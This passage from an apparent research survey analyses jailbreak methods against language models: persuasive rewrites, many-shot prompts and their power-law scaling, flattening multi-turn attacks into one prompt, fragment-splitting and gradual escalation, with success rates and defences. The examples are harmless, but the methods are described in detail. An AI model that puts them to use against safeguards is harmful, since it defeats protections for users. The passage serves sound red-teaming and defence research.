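| Phi-4 | 0.8 | 29.4 | 39.2 | 67.1 |

Persuasive rewrites had a higher success rate than the plain request on every model, but the comparison favours them because a request counted as broken if any of its seven rewrites worked, while the plain version had one attempt. Many of the successful replies may also have contained little harmful information. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much a reply contained, persuasive prompts averaged only 0.08 on Llama 3, although that average probably includes the rewrites that failed.

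The most effective principle again varied, this time by target model. Authority worked best on Gemma 3 and Phi-4 and worst on Llama 3. All six models came out by early 2025, so the results don't show how well a single persuasive message works on the leading models of late 2026.

### Form and meaning

Suppose someone sends a library the request "Renew my atlas". A cipher that moves each letter one place forward in the alphabet turns it into "Sfofx nz bumbt". A persuasive rewording might be "I'm halfway through the atlas, and nobody seems to be waiting for it. Could I please keep it a little longer?"

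The cipher is a transformation of form, because its rule involves only characters. Whoever writes the rewording, which is a transformation of meaning, has to know that an atlas is a book, that renewing a book means keeping it longer, and that a librarian cares whether other people want it.

Strictly speaking, a language model also computes its output from characters alone, but persuasive rewriting requires the computation to contain much more knowledge of the world than the cipher does. Nonsense words show the difference. The cipher turns "Blonk my frimp" into "Cmpol nz gsjnq" as easily as it encodes real words, but nobody can argue for blonking a frimp, because nobody knows what that would involve.

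All 20 of Huang's transformations can be applied to meaningless text. It is less clear whether some h4rm3l primitives depend on meaning. One asks the auxiliary model to replace every word with a rarer synonym, which a program could also do by looking words up in a thesaurus. But "plant" can mean a flower or a factory, and the right synonym depends on which one the sentence is about. Translation has the same difficulty.

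Adding a fixed plea to a request is a transformation of form, even though the plea's words are persuasive. A program can put "It would mean a great deal to me" in front of any request, including nonsense, and can remove it again, so the transformation would satisfy Huang's rule that every transformation must have an inverse. Persuasion needs a transformation of meaning only when the argument has to suit the particular request.

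Zeng and colleagues' tests of defences suggest that the distinction matters in practice. On GPT-4, inserting random characters into persuasive prompts lowered the ASR only from 92% to 86%, and breaking words into unusual pieces lowered it to 76%. Using a separate model to strip out the persuasion and pass on only the core request lowered it to 2%. The pattern was weaker on Llama 2, where breaking up the words lowered the ASR from 92% to 24%. Zeng and colleagues think the GPT models were better at understanding altered text.

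The summarising model was trained only on persuasive prompts and harmless ones, but it also worked against ready-made templates that place a request in an imaginary scene. These templates succeeded in 376 of 3,850 attempts on Claude 2 without the summariser, and in none with it. A defence that extracts the meaning of a prompt can therefore remove a fixed template as well as a tailored argument.

### What the program no longer shows

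Anyone who has the cipher program and the request can work out the message by hand. The persuasion program contains only the name of a technique. An auxiliary model supplies the wording, and the program does not specify which model, because the h4rm3l software calls whichever one the user has set up.

Researchers have therefore run the same attack with several rewriters. Zeng and colleagues used their fine-tuned GPT-3.5, while Doumbouya and colleagues gave an auxiliary model the published definitions and examples and asked it to imitate them. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), which builds safety benchmarks out of existing attacks, classes the method as a "transformation function" and runs it with both GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B. Each rewriter produces a different function under the same name, so a success does not show how much is due to the technique and how much to the model that applied it.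 Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues list relying on a single rewriter as a limitation of their work.

The wording also changes from run to run under h4rm3l's default settings, but this is easy to fix. Zeng and colleagues had their rewriter pick the most probable word at each step, which should give the same text every time if the model does not change.

The lack of an inverse is a deeper problem, because "Renew my atlas" and "Let me keep my atlas longer" could both become the same polite letter. Zeng and colleagues trained the summarising model on pairs of persuasive prompts and their originals, so it acts as an approximate inverse. It recovers the gist, which is enough to make the target refuse. It also seems to lose details that matter in ordinary use, because GPT-4's score on a general helpfulness test fell from 8.97 to 6.65 out of 10 when the summariser processed the prompts first.

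The rewrite may also drift into a different request. "Could you explain how renewals work?" is a courteous version of the library request, but a full answer would not change the atlas's due date. The auxiliary model's safety training can cause this drift. When Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a persuasive version of a request about self-harm, it wrote a request for help with coping instead.

In one persuasion program that Doumbouya and colleagues print in full, they tell the auxiliary model that an answer to the new request must also answer the old one, but the code does not check whether it does. If the auxiliary model refuses, the program treats the refusal as the rewritten request and passes it on.

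Three annotators checked 240 of Zeng and colleagues' rewrites and found that 92.9% used the intended technique correctly. They were also meant to check that each rewrite kept the original intent, but the study gives no separate figure for that.

Drift can also make an attack look more successful than it was. In one of the study's successful examples, the original request was for tips on running a familiar email fraud. The rewriter turned it into a request to explain how such frauds work so that people could resist them, and the target's answer reads much like a consumer warning. The easiest way to make a request more acceptable is often to change what it asks for. Because the topic stays the same, a judge who compares the reply with the original request can catch the substitution only by checking whether the reply would help with the original aim.

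### Model calls and library calls

A critic could object that a language explains nothing if it calls a model for its hardest step. If "persuade" can be a primitive, so can "jailbreak", which would use an auxiliary model to write whatever prompt seemed likely to work. A language with that primitive could describe a vast range of single-message attacks in one word, but nobody would learn anything about the attacks from reading the programs.

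Every programming language relies on library calls. The Base64 step in a h4rm3l program also runs code that someone else wrote, and this doesn't make the program less clear. The program still shows the order of the steps. One of Doumbouya and colleagues' own attacks has the auxiliary model rewrite the request persuasively, replaces the words with rarer synonyms, and then adds two role-playing frames. A researcher can remove the persuasion step, or replace it with a different technique, and measure how the success rate changes.

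The critic is right that the name of a persuasion technique leaves most of the attack unspecified, although the reply is also right that a program can be useful without spelling out every step. The name "Base64" is enough to determine the function because Base64 has a public standard, and any two correct implementations give the same output for the same input. By contrast, many different texts would fit Zeng and colleagues' definition of a logical appeal, which is the use of logic or reasoning to influence people, "not necessarily with lots of information".

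A persuasion primitive is more like a random-number generator than like Base64. A random-number generator's individual outputs are unpredictable, but programmers can rely on it because they know the outputs' statistical properties. A persuasion primitive could be specified in the same way. Its makers would fix the model version, the instruction and the sampling settings, and report how often the rewrites use the right technique and how often they keep the original request. The 92.9% figure is the first of these rates for one rewriter. Without the rest of the specification, a success rate for "logical appeal" measures only one model's attempts at it.

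A strict language such as Huang's, which requires an exact inverse, therefore cannot express a tailored persuasive message. A permissive language such as h4rm3l can, but someone reading the program cannot tell what the message will contain or why it might work.

### Persuasion over several messages

Some of the 40 techniques need more than one message. Foot-in-the-door begins with a small request to prepare for a larger one. Door-in-the-face begins with a request so large that the listener refuses, then retreats to a smaller one. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that such techniques depend on a conversation, which their attack does not have. Their rewriter could only imitate a conversation, as in its example of an appeal to loyalty, which mentions "our past discussions" although none had taken place.

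A borrower who can converse with the librarian might first ask whether anyone is waiting for the atlas. If nobody is, the borrower asks to renew it; otherwise, the borrower asks to copy one map before returning it. The second message depends on the librarian's answer, so the borrower is following a policy that no function of the original request can replace. The attacker in Zeng and colleagues' second experiment used much less information, moving to the next technique in a new conversation after a failure, whatever the target had said in refusing. *PsychJail* (2026) describes such earlier work as static templates and instead trains a policy that chooses persuasive tactics over several turns.

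## Long prompts filled with many examples

An attacker can also write both sides of a conversation and send it as one message. In many-shot jailbreaking, the message contains dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges in which an AI assistant complies with requests it should refuse. The real request comes last, and the target model tends to comply with it too.

The attack relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For instance, a model given a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next English word into French, as Ackerman and Panickssery explain in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025). Researchers call each example a shot. As a harmless example of the attack, suppose a developer has trained a chatbot never to answer in rhyme. A user could paste in 200 invented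 exchanges in which a chatbot answers ordinary questions in rhyme, then ask about the weather. If the attack works, the chatbot will give the forecast in rhyme.

### The experiments of 2024

The attack became practical when context windows grew. A context window is the amount of text a model can read at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). The longest grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023.

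In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) had a model without safety training write hundreds of questions with compliant answers. They shuffled the pairs, formatted them as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, added the real request at the end, and sent everything as a single query. Some requests asked for help with misuse, such as disinformation. Others were yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, or innocent questions that a jailbroken model would answer with an insult.

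On Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with five examples but worked consistently with 256. The success rate for the misuse requests was still rising at the longest prompts tried, nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B.

The examples did not have to cover the topic of the final request. When that request involved deception, examples only about discrimination failed, but a mixture of examples on every topic except deception worked as well as the standard attack. An attacker therefore doesn't need answers of the kind they want in order to use the method.

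### What doubling the examples does

Success rates are a poor guide when an attack almost never works, because a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand looks like 0% both times. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model gave to a particular harmful answer. They found that its average negative logarithm, here called the loss, followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\ \text{examples})\big] = Cn^{-\alpha} + K$$

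Here n is the number of examples, C sets the starting level, α sets how fast the loss falls, and K is a floor the loss can't fall below, however many examples are added. A lower loss means a more probable answer, and a loss of 0 would mean certainty.

This example uses made-up values of C = 6, α = 0.5 and K = 0, and assumes the answer is a single word, so a loss of L corresponds to a probability of e^(−L).

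| Examples | Loss | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4.24 | 1.4% |
| 16 | 1.50 | 22% |
| 32 | 1.06 | 35% |
| 64 | 0.75 | 47% |
| 128 | 0.53 | 59% |
| 256 | 0.38 | 69% |

Each doubling of the number of examples multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71. The resulting increase in probability varies, from about one percentage point when going from one example to two, to 12 points from 16 to 32, and 10 points from 128 to 256. If K were 0.5 instead of 0, the probability could never exceed 61%.

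For longer answers, the loss cannot be converted into an attack success rate this way. The insulting replies in the experiments had losses of around 100, so the chance of any exact wording was negligible, but the model could still insult the user in other words. The law describes a trend, and measuring how often the attack succeeds still requires sampling and judging replies.

The formula also helps compare defences. In the case above, 64 examples bring the loss down to 0.75. If a defence doubled C to 12, the attacker would need 256 examples to reach the same loss. If it instead halved α to 0.25, the attacker would need 4,096. If α were 0, adding examples would not reduce the loss at all.

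Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on harmless tasks such as trivia and common-sense questions, which suggests that the attack uses the same ability as ordinary in-context learning. A developer who suppressed that ability would lose something users want. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger values of α.

### Defences

Ordinary safety training raised C but did not lower α. Anil and colleagues then trained models specifically to respond harmlessly to attacks with up to ten examples. This again made the models safer when prompts contained few examples, but adding more examples still lowered the loss at about the same rate, so the attack still worked with longer prompts.

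Changing the prompt was a more effective defense. With 205 examples, the attack succeeded on 61% of requests about deception. Placing examples of refusals before the prompt lowered this only to 54%, but adding warnings before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. The researchers left open how much such warnings would interfere with ordinary use. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of the research, notes that a shorter context window would prevent the attack entirely but would also remove the benefits of long inputs.

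Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation for the limited effect of training. They model in-context learning as Bayesian updating: the model starts with a probability for each kind of text it might be continuing, and every example shifts those probabilities. With only two kinds of text, a compliant dialogue and a refusing one, the odds after n identical examples are

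$$\text{odds}_n = \text{odds}_0 \times r^n$$

where r is how many times likelier the example is in a compliant dialogue than in a refusing one. If r is 2 and the initial odds of compliance are 1 to 1,000, ten examples make the odds roughly even, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Training that cut the initial odds to one in a million would cost the attacker only ten more examples. When Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its instruction and safety training, they found that the training had lowered the initial probability of harmful behaviour but not how readily the model learned it from examples.

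Ackerman and Panickssery got a more encouraging result on the same model. They trained it on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that ended in harmless replies. In half of these attacks, they replaced the usual user and assistant labels with invented ones. After the training, added examples helped the attacker less, and on some tests they didn't help at all. With 48 examples of insulting replies, judges found 3% to 4% of the model's answers acceptable before the training and 97% to 100% after it. The model still learned a harmless task from examples as well as before.

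They attribute the difference from the earlier study to the invented labels in the training data. Without those labels, the training did not generalise. But they tested only one small model, with room for only about 48 examples. Extrapolating from one of their datasets, they estimate that the trained model would begin to fail at around 256 examples.

### Length, content and format

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the success of these attacks depended mainly on the length of the prompt. It tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, varying the number of examples in prompts of the same length. On the Llama models, harmless examples worked at least as well as harmful ones, and so did a single exchange repeated hundreds of times and even meaningless placeholder Latin. The usual explanation for these attacks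 is that the target continues a pattern of compliance, but in that case the content of the examples should matter a great deal.

Pattern-copying does not easily explain these results, since placeholder Latin contains no examples of compliance to copy. However, the prompts also began with an adversarial instruction that gave the model a secret role, and the models mostly resisted when a safe instruction replaced it. The filler may therefore have weakened the models' resistance to that instruction without teaching them anything.

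Kim and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training. In that version, only the harmful examples increased harmful answers, as the usual explanation predicts. Models probably do continue patterns, and their safety training probably also becomes less reliable in long prompts. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the model's training.

More context does not always help the attacker. In Kim and colleagues' tests, success often peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. In *PANDAS*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) ran the plain many-shot attack on Llama 3.1 8B with the 520 AdvBench requests, allowing three attempts at each. The success rate rose from 3% with 8 examples to 32% with 32 and 45% with 64, then fell to 42% with 128. On Qwen 2.5 7B it never exceeded 11%. Ma and colleagues suggest that small models make poor use of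 very long prompts, or that developers had trained some of these models against attacks of particular lengths.

Length has similarly uneven effects outside many-shot attacks. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, often with tools. It padded their tasks with 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of other text. At the same length, some models refused more often and others less.

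For the leading models of 2026, the evidence is indirect. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with a small number of examples. Harmful content written as direct questions and answers never got past the model's safety training, while the same content in an abstract format did so 58% of the time. But in a ranking by the security company Adversa AI, based on 250 attempts per model at this kind of attack, only one attempt succeeded against GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting, and none succeeded against GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The 58% rate may therefore depend heavily on the model's settings or the details of the prompt.

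*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that fixed h4rm3l programs almost never worked on either model, but that figure covers a whole family of programs and is weak evidence about a prompt with hundreds of examples. None of these three studies repeats the 2024 experiment, which used hundreds of plain exchanges, on a current model. The results therefore do not establish that the original attack has stopped working on the best-defended models, though it may well have.

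### A very long constant

Many-shot jailbreaking is easy to write as a string transformation. Ma and colleagues describe the attack as a prefix followed by the request:

$$p_n(x) = d_1 d_2 \ldots d_n\, x$$

Each d is an invented exchange, and x is the request. A stateless h4rm3l program can produce this prompt using the primitive that adds fixed text around a request. The prefix would also satisfy Huang's rule about inverses, as a fixed plea would. In this respect, many-shot jailbreaking fits the form better than tailored persuasion does.

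Stateless string-transformation languages can therefore express the attack, but they describe it badly. The main finding of the 2024 study is about how the outcome changes with n, the number of example exchanges in the prompt. In a program that consists of a fixed prefix, n cannot be adjusted and is only implicit in the prefix's length. A programmer could make n adjustable by using the generic Python primitive to draw exchanges from a file, but then most of the attack would be in the file.

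The prefix also doesn't show where the examples came from. Anil and colleagues needed a model without safety training to write theirs, and the mix of topics affected whether the examples worked. Kim and colleagues took their examples from public datasets and found no consistent advantage in mixing topics. They suggest that the different sources might explain the disagreement. Two programs that both add "256 examples" could therefore perform very differently. To make a result reproducible, a researcher would have to report the examples' source, topics and labels, as well as the total length.

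Anil and colleagues strengthened the attack by applying a second jailbreak to each example separately, which is also hard to express in a h4rm3l chain. A step that adds an opening phrase would add it only once, either to the request or to the front of the entire prompt. Adding the phrase to each of 200 examples requires custom code that treats the text as a list.

The automatic search would have trouble finding the attack. It shows the auxiliary model 15 example programs, and if each contained a 70,000-token prefix, they would take up about a million tokens in total. The search also could not easily build up from a short version. On Claude 2.0, a program with only five examples in its prefix would have scored 0%, so the search would not have added it to the pool. The loss might already have been falling, but the search would not have detected this because it scores only the replies.

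### Why an invented dialogue is not a conversation

Suppose a pasted dialogue has a user ask for a favourite plant, an assistant answer "lavender", and the user reply, "Why lavender?" In a real conversation, the target might have chosen a fern, and "Why lavender?" would have made no sense. The pasted dialogue avoids this problem because the attacker writes both parts.

In *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn interaction, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between static tests of language models, where the transcript is fixed in advance, and interactive tests, where the model's reply affects what it reads next. A many-shot prompt is static however many exchanges it contains, because the attacker finishes writing it before the target produces anything. The attacker therefore learns nothing from the target while writing the prompt, and the target gives no intermediate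 answer that a later message could build on.

The two also differ in how the text reaches the model. Chat systems mark each message with a role, such as user or assistant, and Ackerman and Panickssery explain that training teaches models to interpret the roles differently. The model normally wrote the messages marked as the assistant's, but a user message may contain anything. A dialogue pasted into one user message is all marked as user text, including the lines labeled "Assistant".

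Anil and colleagues note that their basic attack needs a programming interface that accepts an invented message history. This version has the attacker supply a list of messages with roles, which is more than a plain text-to-text function can produce and breaks Wei and colleagues' rule against changing the message history. Even so, the target did not write the replies in that list.

Imitation labels can still be effective. When Anil and colleagues swapped the labels, translated them or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", C changed but α hardly did. As the examples accumulated, the model's internal representations of the substitute labels also became more like those of the real ones. The labels mattered more for Ackerman and Panickssery's small model. Before any extra training, and after 48 examples (28 in one of the three datasets), it gave acceptable answers to 54% to 79% of harmful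 requests when the labels were real and to at least 99% when they were invented. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the model could not parse the unfamiliar labels, so a larger model might give fewer acceptable answers.

In their 2026 systematization of multi-turn jailbreaks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues include an attack if it involves at least two queries and the target's replies to them, or if it coordinates several conversations. They explicitly exclude single prompts that contain fabricated dialogues, so a message with 256 invented exchanges counts as one turn.

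## Conversations planned in advance

In an open-loop attack, the attacker writes every message before sending the first. For example, suppose a developer has trained a library chatbot never to write in rhyme. A user who wants a poem prepares two messages, one asking for a lively description of a book and one asking for the same description in verse.

The chatbot cannot change these messages, so the plan looks very much like a string transformation, except that it has two outputs with a reply between them. If that difference has no effect on the target, a language of single prompts can leave out planned conversations without losing anything.

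### Is a conversation just a long string?

There is a good argument that a conversation planned in advance is only a slow way of delivering one long text. Unless a product adds a memory feature, a language model carries nothing from one turn to the next except the text of the dialogue, which it reads as one sequence of tokens. If an attacker could submit the exact sequence that comes before the last reply, each possible reply would be as probable as in the real conversation.

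The argument is right about the model, but an attacker typing into a chat window can't submit that sequence, because the chat software assembles it and adds the role markers that separate user turns from assistant turns. These markers are usually special tokens that a user can't type, so a dialogue pasted into one message remains a single user turn.

The attacker also doesn't write the replies. For a plan with two messages, m₁ and m₂, the chance of success is

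$$P(\text{success}\mid m_1,m_2)=\sum_{r_1}P(r_1\mid m_1)\,P(\text{success}\mid m_1,r_1,m_2)$$

where r₁ is the target's first reply. The formula averages over all the first replies that the target might write. Suppose the library chatbot's first description is playful 60% of the time and formal 40% of the time, and that it then agrees to write verse in 70% of cases after a playful description but only 10% after a formal one. The plan succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 46%.

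Suppose the user flattens the plan by writing a playful description themselves and pasting it into a single message with the request for verse. If the chatbot responded to this text as it does to its own words, the plan would succeed 70% of the time, because the user would no longer risk a formal first reply. If the pasted description had no influence, the success rate might be 5%. Flattening can make an attack more or less likely to succeed, and only an experiment can show which.

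The first reply varies because the target samples its words at random. If the target is deterministic, the sum has only one term, but the conversation still differs from a flattened copy in its role markers and in who wrote the reply.

### Turning conversations into single prompts

*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim et al., 2025) tested flattening on 537 conversations in which human red-teamers had jailbroken a model. The method, called M2S for "multi-turn to single-turn", discards the model's replies and puts the human's messages into one prompt, as a bulleted list, a numbered list or a list inside code. The conversion follows fixed rules and needs no auxiliary model. The table gives the ASR in percent.

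| Target | Original messages in turn | Bullets | Numbers | Code | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 81.4 | 68.2 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0 | 63.1 | 62.6 | 59.2 | 70.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 95.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5 | 83.2 | 87.3 | 88.6 | 95.5 |

When an attack counted as successful if any of the three layouts worked, the flattened version beat the original conversation on every model, by up to 17.5 points. But this scoring gives the flattened attack three chances and the conversation only one. Individually, the layouts did better than the conversation in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in the other six. On Llama 3 70B, each layout did worse than the conversation, though the three combined did better.

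Flattened prompts also seem to get less complete answers. Ha and colleagues scored each reply from 0 to 1 for harmfulness and counted 0.25 or more as a success, a threshold they chose to match human labels. If only a perfect 1 counts, an individual flattened layout beat the conversation in only two of the twelve comparisons. On GPT-4o mini, 31.7% of the conversations got a perfect score, compared with 15.6% to 22.9% for the flattened versions.

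Both sides of this comparison are open-loop, meaning that neither adapts to the model's replies. Every conversation in the collection succeeded when a person first held it, but only 71.5% worked on GPT-4o, because the researchers sent the old messages unchanged to a new model. The people who wrote them would presumably have changed course when GPT-4o refused. The results therefore show that flattening a fixed script into one prompt often reduces its success rate only a little, but not that one prompt can replace a skilled human attacker.

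The effect also depended on the tactic. Flattening tended to help conversations that relied on irrelevant, distracting instructions and hurt those that told the model to carry on after a refusal, presumably because a single message contains no earlier refusal to carry on from.

*X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up by some of the same researchers that covers newer models. It uses an auxiliary model to propose new layouts and raises the threshold for success to 0.70. The paper defines flattening as a function τ that takes a whole dialogue and returns one prompt, although τ uses only the user's messages. If a plan s turns a request x into a list of messages, then τ(s(x)) is a single text that depends only on x. A string-transformation language can therefore express a flattened version of every open-loop attack, though this doesn't establish how well that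 version works.

Kim, Ha and colleagues sent 100 prompts in each of five layouts to each of five models. The flattened prompts succeeded 64.8% of the time on Qwen3 235B, 64.4% on GPT-4.1 and 47.0% on Claude 4 Sonnet. All 500 attempts on each of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed. Those failures may not be due to flattening, because the test did not include the original conversations, which might have failed too. Layout made little difference overall. Averaged over the five models, the two new layouts succeeded 36.6% and 33.2% of the time, and the three old ones between 34.6% and 36.0%.

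### The same content in different formats

M2S drops the replies and adds its own instructions, so it changes more than the number of turns. Two 2024 studies kept the attacker's content the same and varied the format. The models they tested are now old, and their success rates are of historical interest, but the comparisons are still useful.

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, used an attack in which ordinary words stand for other words. In their harmless example, a request to build an interesting birdhouse stands for a request to write an academic paper. They sent each attack once as a single prompt and once in pieces, with the word list spread over several messages. In 382 hand-labelled test cases on eight models, the single prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time and the conversations 24.1%.

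The averages are close, but the two formats often failed on different requests. Among the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single prompt. Among those that worked on GPT-3.5, 33.3% worked only as a single prompt and none only as a conversation. This is partly because GPT-3.5 understood 25.0% of the single prompts but only 16.7% of the conversations. Splitting up the code seems to have made it harder to understand.

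Chance could also explain much of the difference between formats, because the researchers ran each prompt only once per format. Suppose the format made no difference, and every run succeeded independently with probability 2/3. Two runs of the same attack would have different outcomes 4/9 of the time, and at least one would succeed 8/9 of the time. Half of the attacks that worked at all would therefore work in only one format, which matches the overall share for Claude 3 Opus. With a lower success rate, that share would be even larger.

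The lopsided direction is better evidence than the amount of disagreement, but the numbers are small. The percentages for Claude 3 Opus match 5 attacks and 1 attack out of 12. If those are the counts, six tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that random variation may affect the size of the effect but doubt that it explains all of it.

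Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) collected much more data in *Jigsaw Puzzles*. Their attack splits a question into fragments that look harmless separately, sends them one message at a time, and asks the target to answer the reassembled question. They tried each of 189 questions five times per model and repeated the whole experiment three times.

The researchers compared this real conversation with two shorter routes. One put all the fragments into a single message. The other simulated the conversation in a single submission of alternating user and model messages, using typical replies they had collected from real runs. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

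| Target | Real conversation | Simulated conversation | One message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.81 | 17.57 | 10.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.63 | 89.10 | 38.48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.70 | 44.52 | 35.06 |
| GPT-4 | 93.65 | 91.96 | 90.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.88 | 86.88 | 87.87 |

The results on Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 support the long-string argument well, since the format hardly mattered. On GPT-4o mini, one message did much worse than a conversation, but a simulated conversation did as well as a real one. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the simulation closed about half the gap between a single message and a real conversation. GPT-4o is the clearest counterexample, because a tester who sent only single messages would have measured a success rate of 11%, while the same fragments worked 67% of the time in a real conversation.

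The experiment doesn't show why GPT-4o was so different. The simulated replies were typical ones from other runs, so they may have fitted the particular question poorly, or the model may have responded differently to text it had not just written. But an invented reply could also help the attack. GPT-4o sometimes refused after the last fragment, before the attacker had asked for an answer. When Yang and colleagues replaced that refusal with a short invitation to continue, the success rate rose from 66.8% to 86.3%. Ordinary chat users can't edit the history like this.

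The repeated attempts also show how much the results depended on random sampling. On GPT-4o, 66.8% of attempts succeeded, but 89.4% of questions had at least one success in five attempts. At least 28% of the questions must therefore have succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so one run of a planned conversation is a poor measure of how well the plan works.

### Altering the earlier turns

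In their 2026 study, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that changing the dialogue before a fixed final question made the target less compliant. An inserted refusal had the strongest effect when it came late in the dialogue or replaced the opening scene. This fits the GPT-4o result above, where removing a refusal from the history made the attack more successful.

They removed the components of their attack, STAR, one at a time to see how much each contributed on Llama 3 8B. Removing the accumulated history lowered the failure rate most, by 25.5 points, compared with 17.8 for the invented expert role and 11.6 for the softer rewording of the request. A string transformation can supply the role and the rewording, but a single message can't supply a history that the target helped write.

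STAR uses a judge's score for each reply to choose the next question, so it is not an open-loop attack. These results are evidence that earlier turns affect later replies, but not that a plan written in advance would have produced the same turns. STAR also replaces refusals in the history with harmless stand-ins, so the results don't show that the target's own words have more influence than words the attacker supplies.

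Li, Zhang and colleagues also measured the internal activity of Llama 3 8B. Earlier research had found a direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with refusal, and a larger component along it means the model is closer to refusing. At the final layer, this component was 2.35 for the plain harmful request. It fell to 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third.

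About 94% of the fall had happened by the end of the first turn, before much history could build up, although the researchers describe it as a steady drift away from refusal. The role and the softer wording probably caused most of the fall. A low value also doesn't show that safety training has failed, since the researchers note that ordinary technical discussions and creative writing have low values too. It may only mean that the first message seemed harmless. The measurements are consistent with a large effect from the opening message and a smaller one from later turns, which is roughly what the removal experiment found.

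### Organization or sheer length

Well-planned conversations are usually long, and many-shot prompts show that more text alone can weaken a model's refusals. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues tried to separate the effect of planning from the effect of length in their August 2026 systematization.

The first experiment compared three ways of making the same requests. The attacker asked directly, repeated the request with slight rewording after each refusal, or approached it gradually from safe, related topics. The gradual approach was a published method called FITD ("foot in the door"). The table gives the ASR in percent.

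| Target | Direct request | Repeated request | Gradual approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34 | 37 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43 | 45 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 18 | 71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 9 | 44 |

Repeating the request helped by only 2 to 6 points, although it made the conversation about as long as the gradual approach did. The gradual approach added a further 35 to 59 points. (The size of this advantage depends on the judge, and other researchers have reported much lower rates for FITD.)

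However, repeating a request also fills the history with refusals, which made compliance less likely in the STAR experiments. The comparison may overstate the value of careful ordering, since some of the difference could come from avoiding refusals. FITD revises its messages when the target refuses, so it is not purely open-loop.

Their second experiment is a better test of a fixed plan. The attacker asked a series of questions from a collection graded by harmfulness, then made the real request. Three versions used the same number of turns but changed the order. The questions became steadily more harmful in the first, the attacker reused mild questions throughout the second, and the harm levels came in random order in the third.

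| Target | Ordered | Mild questions repeated | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96 | 96 | 24 |
| Vicuna 13B | 100 | 100 | 28 |
| Mistral | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| ChatGLM | 74 | 66 | 60 |
| Qwen2 | 100 | 96 | 94 |
| Llama 3 | 82 | 46 | 48 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72 | 48 | 66 |

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues write that the ordered version was the strongest on all seven models. No other version beat it, but it tied with the mild questions on both Vicuna models and with the random order on Mistral. On the Vicuna models, a harmless lead-in worked as well as a gradual escalation, and the low rates for the random order suggest that avoiding strongly harmful questions too early mattered most. The best evidence for escalation comes from Llama 3, where the ordered version reached 82% and the other two reached 46% and 48%. All the rates are multiples of two, which suggests 50 requests per cell, so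 the six-point gap between the ordered and random versions on Gemma 2 would be only three requests.

A further experiment varied how quickly the questions became more harmful. Increasing the harm in even steps gave the best average final success rate over the seven models, 90%. But even steps reached only 68% on Llama 3, where a plan that paused early and then rose sharply reached 96%. That uneven plan reached only 28% on Qwen2, where even steps reached 100%. An attacker who has to fix the plan in advance must therefore guess which kind of target it will meet.

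These figures were not very stable, though. On Qwen2, the success rate for even steps went from 100% to 72% and back to 100% as the harmfulness increased, so some of the differences between plans on a single model may be noise. The experiments make it unlikely that length alone explains why planned conversations work, but they don't show that one way of ordering them is best.

### A planner that never reads the replies

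*SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a fixed plan outperformed attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which suggests that reading the replies is not essential. Its attacker is a language model that receives the request and writes all the messages at once, without seeing any replies during the attack.

It does learn from replies during training. The training software sends each list of messages to a practice target, Llama 3.1 8B in the main experiments, and another model scores the final reply. The score is how well the reply matches the original request multiplied by how risky and detailed it is, so an answer to another question scores zero even if it is long and detailed. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring lists more likely.

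The table compares SEMA with some of the attacks that Feng and colleagues tested on AdvBench, with one attempt per request. ADV-LLM is a trained model that adds text to the request, and Crescendo steers a conversation by building on the target's replies.

| Attack | How it chooses its messages | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | full plan in advance | 79.9 | 77.2 | 83.3 |
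| ADV-LLM | single message | 68.1 | 63.7 | 6.7 |
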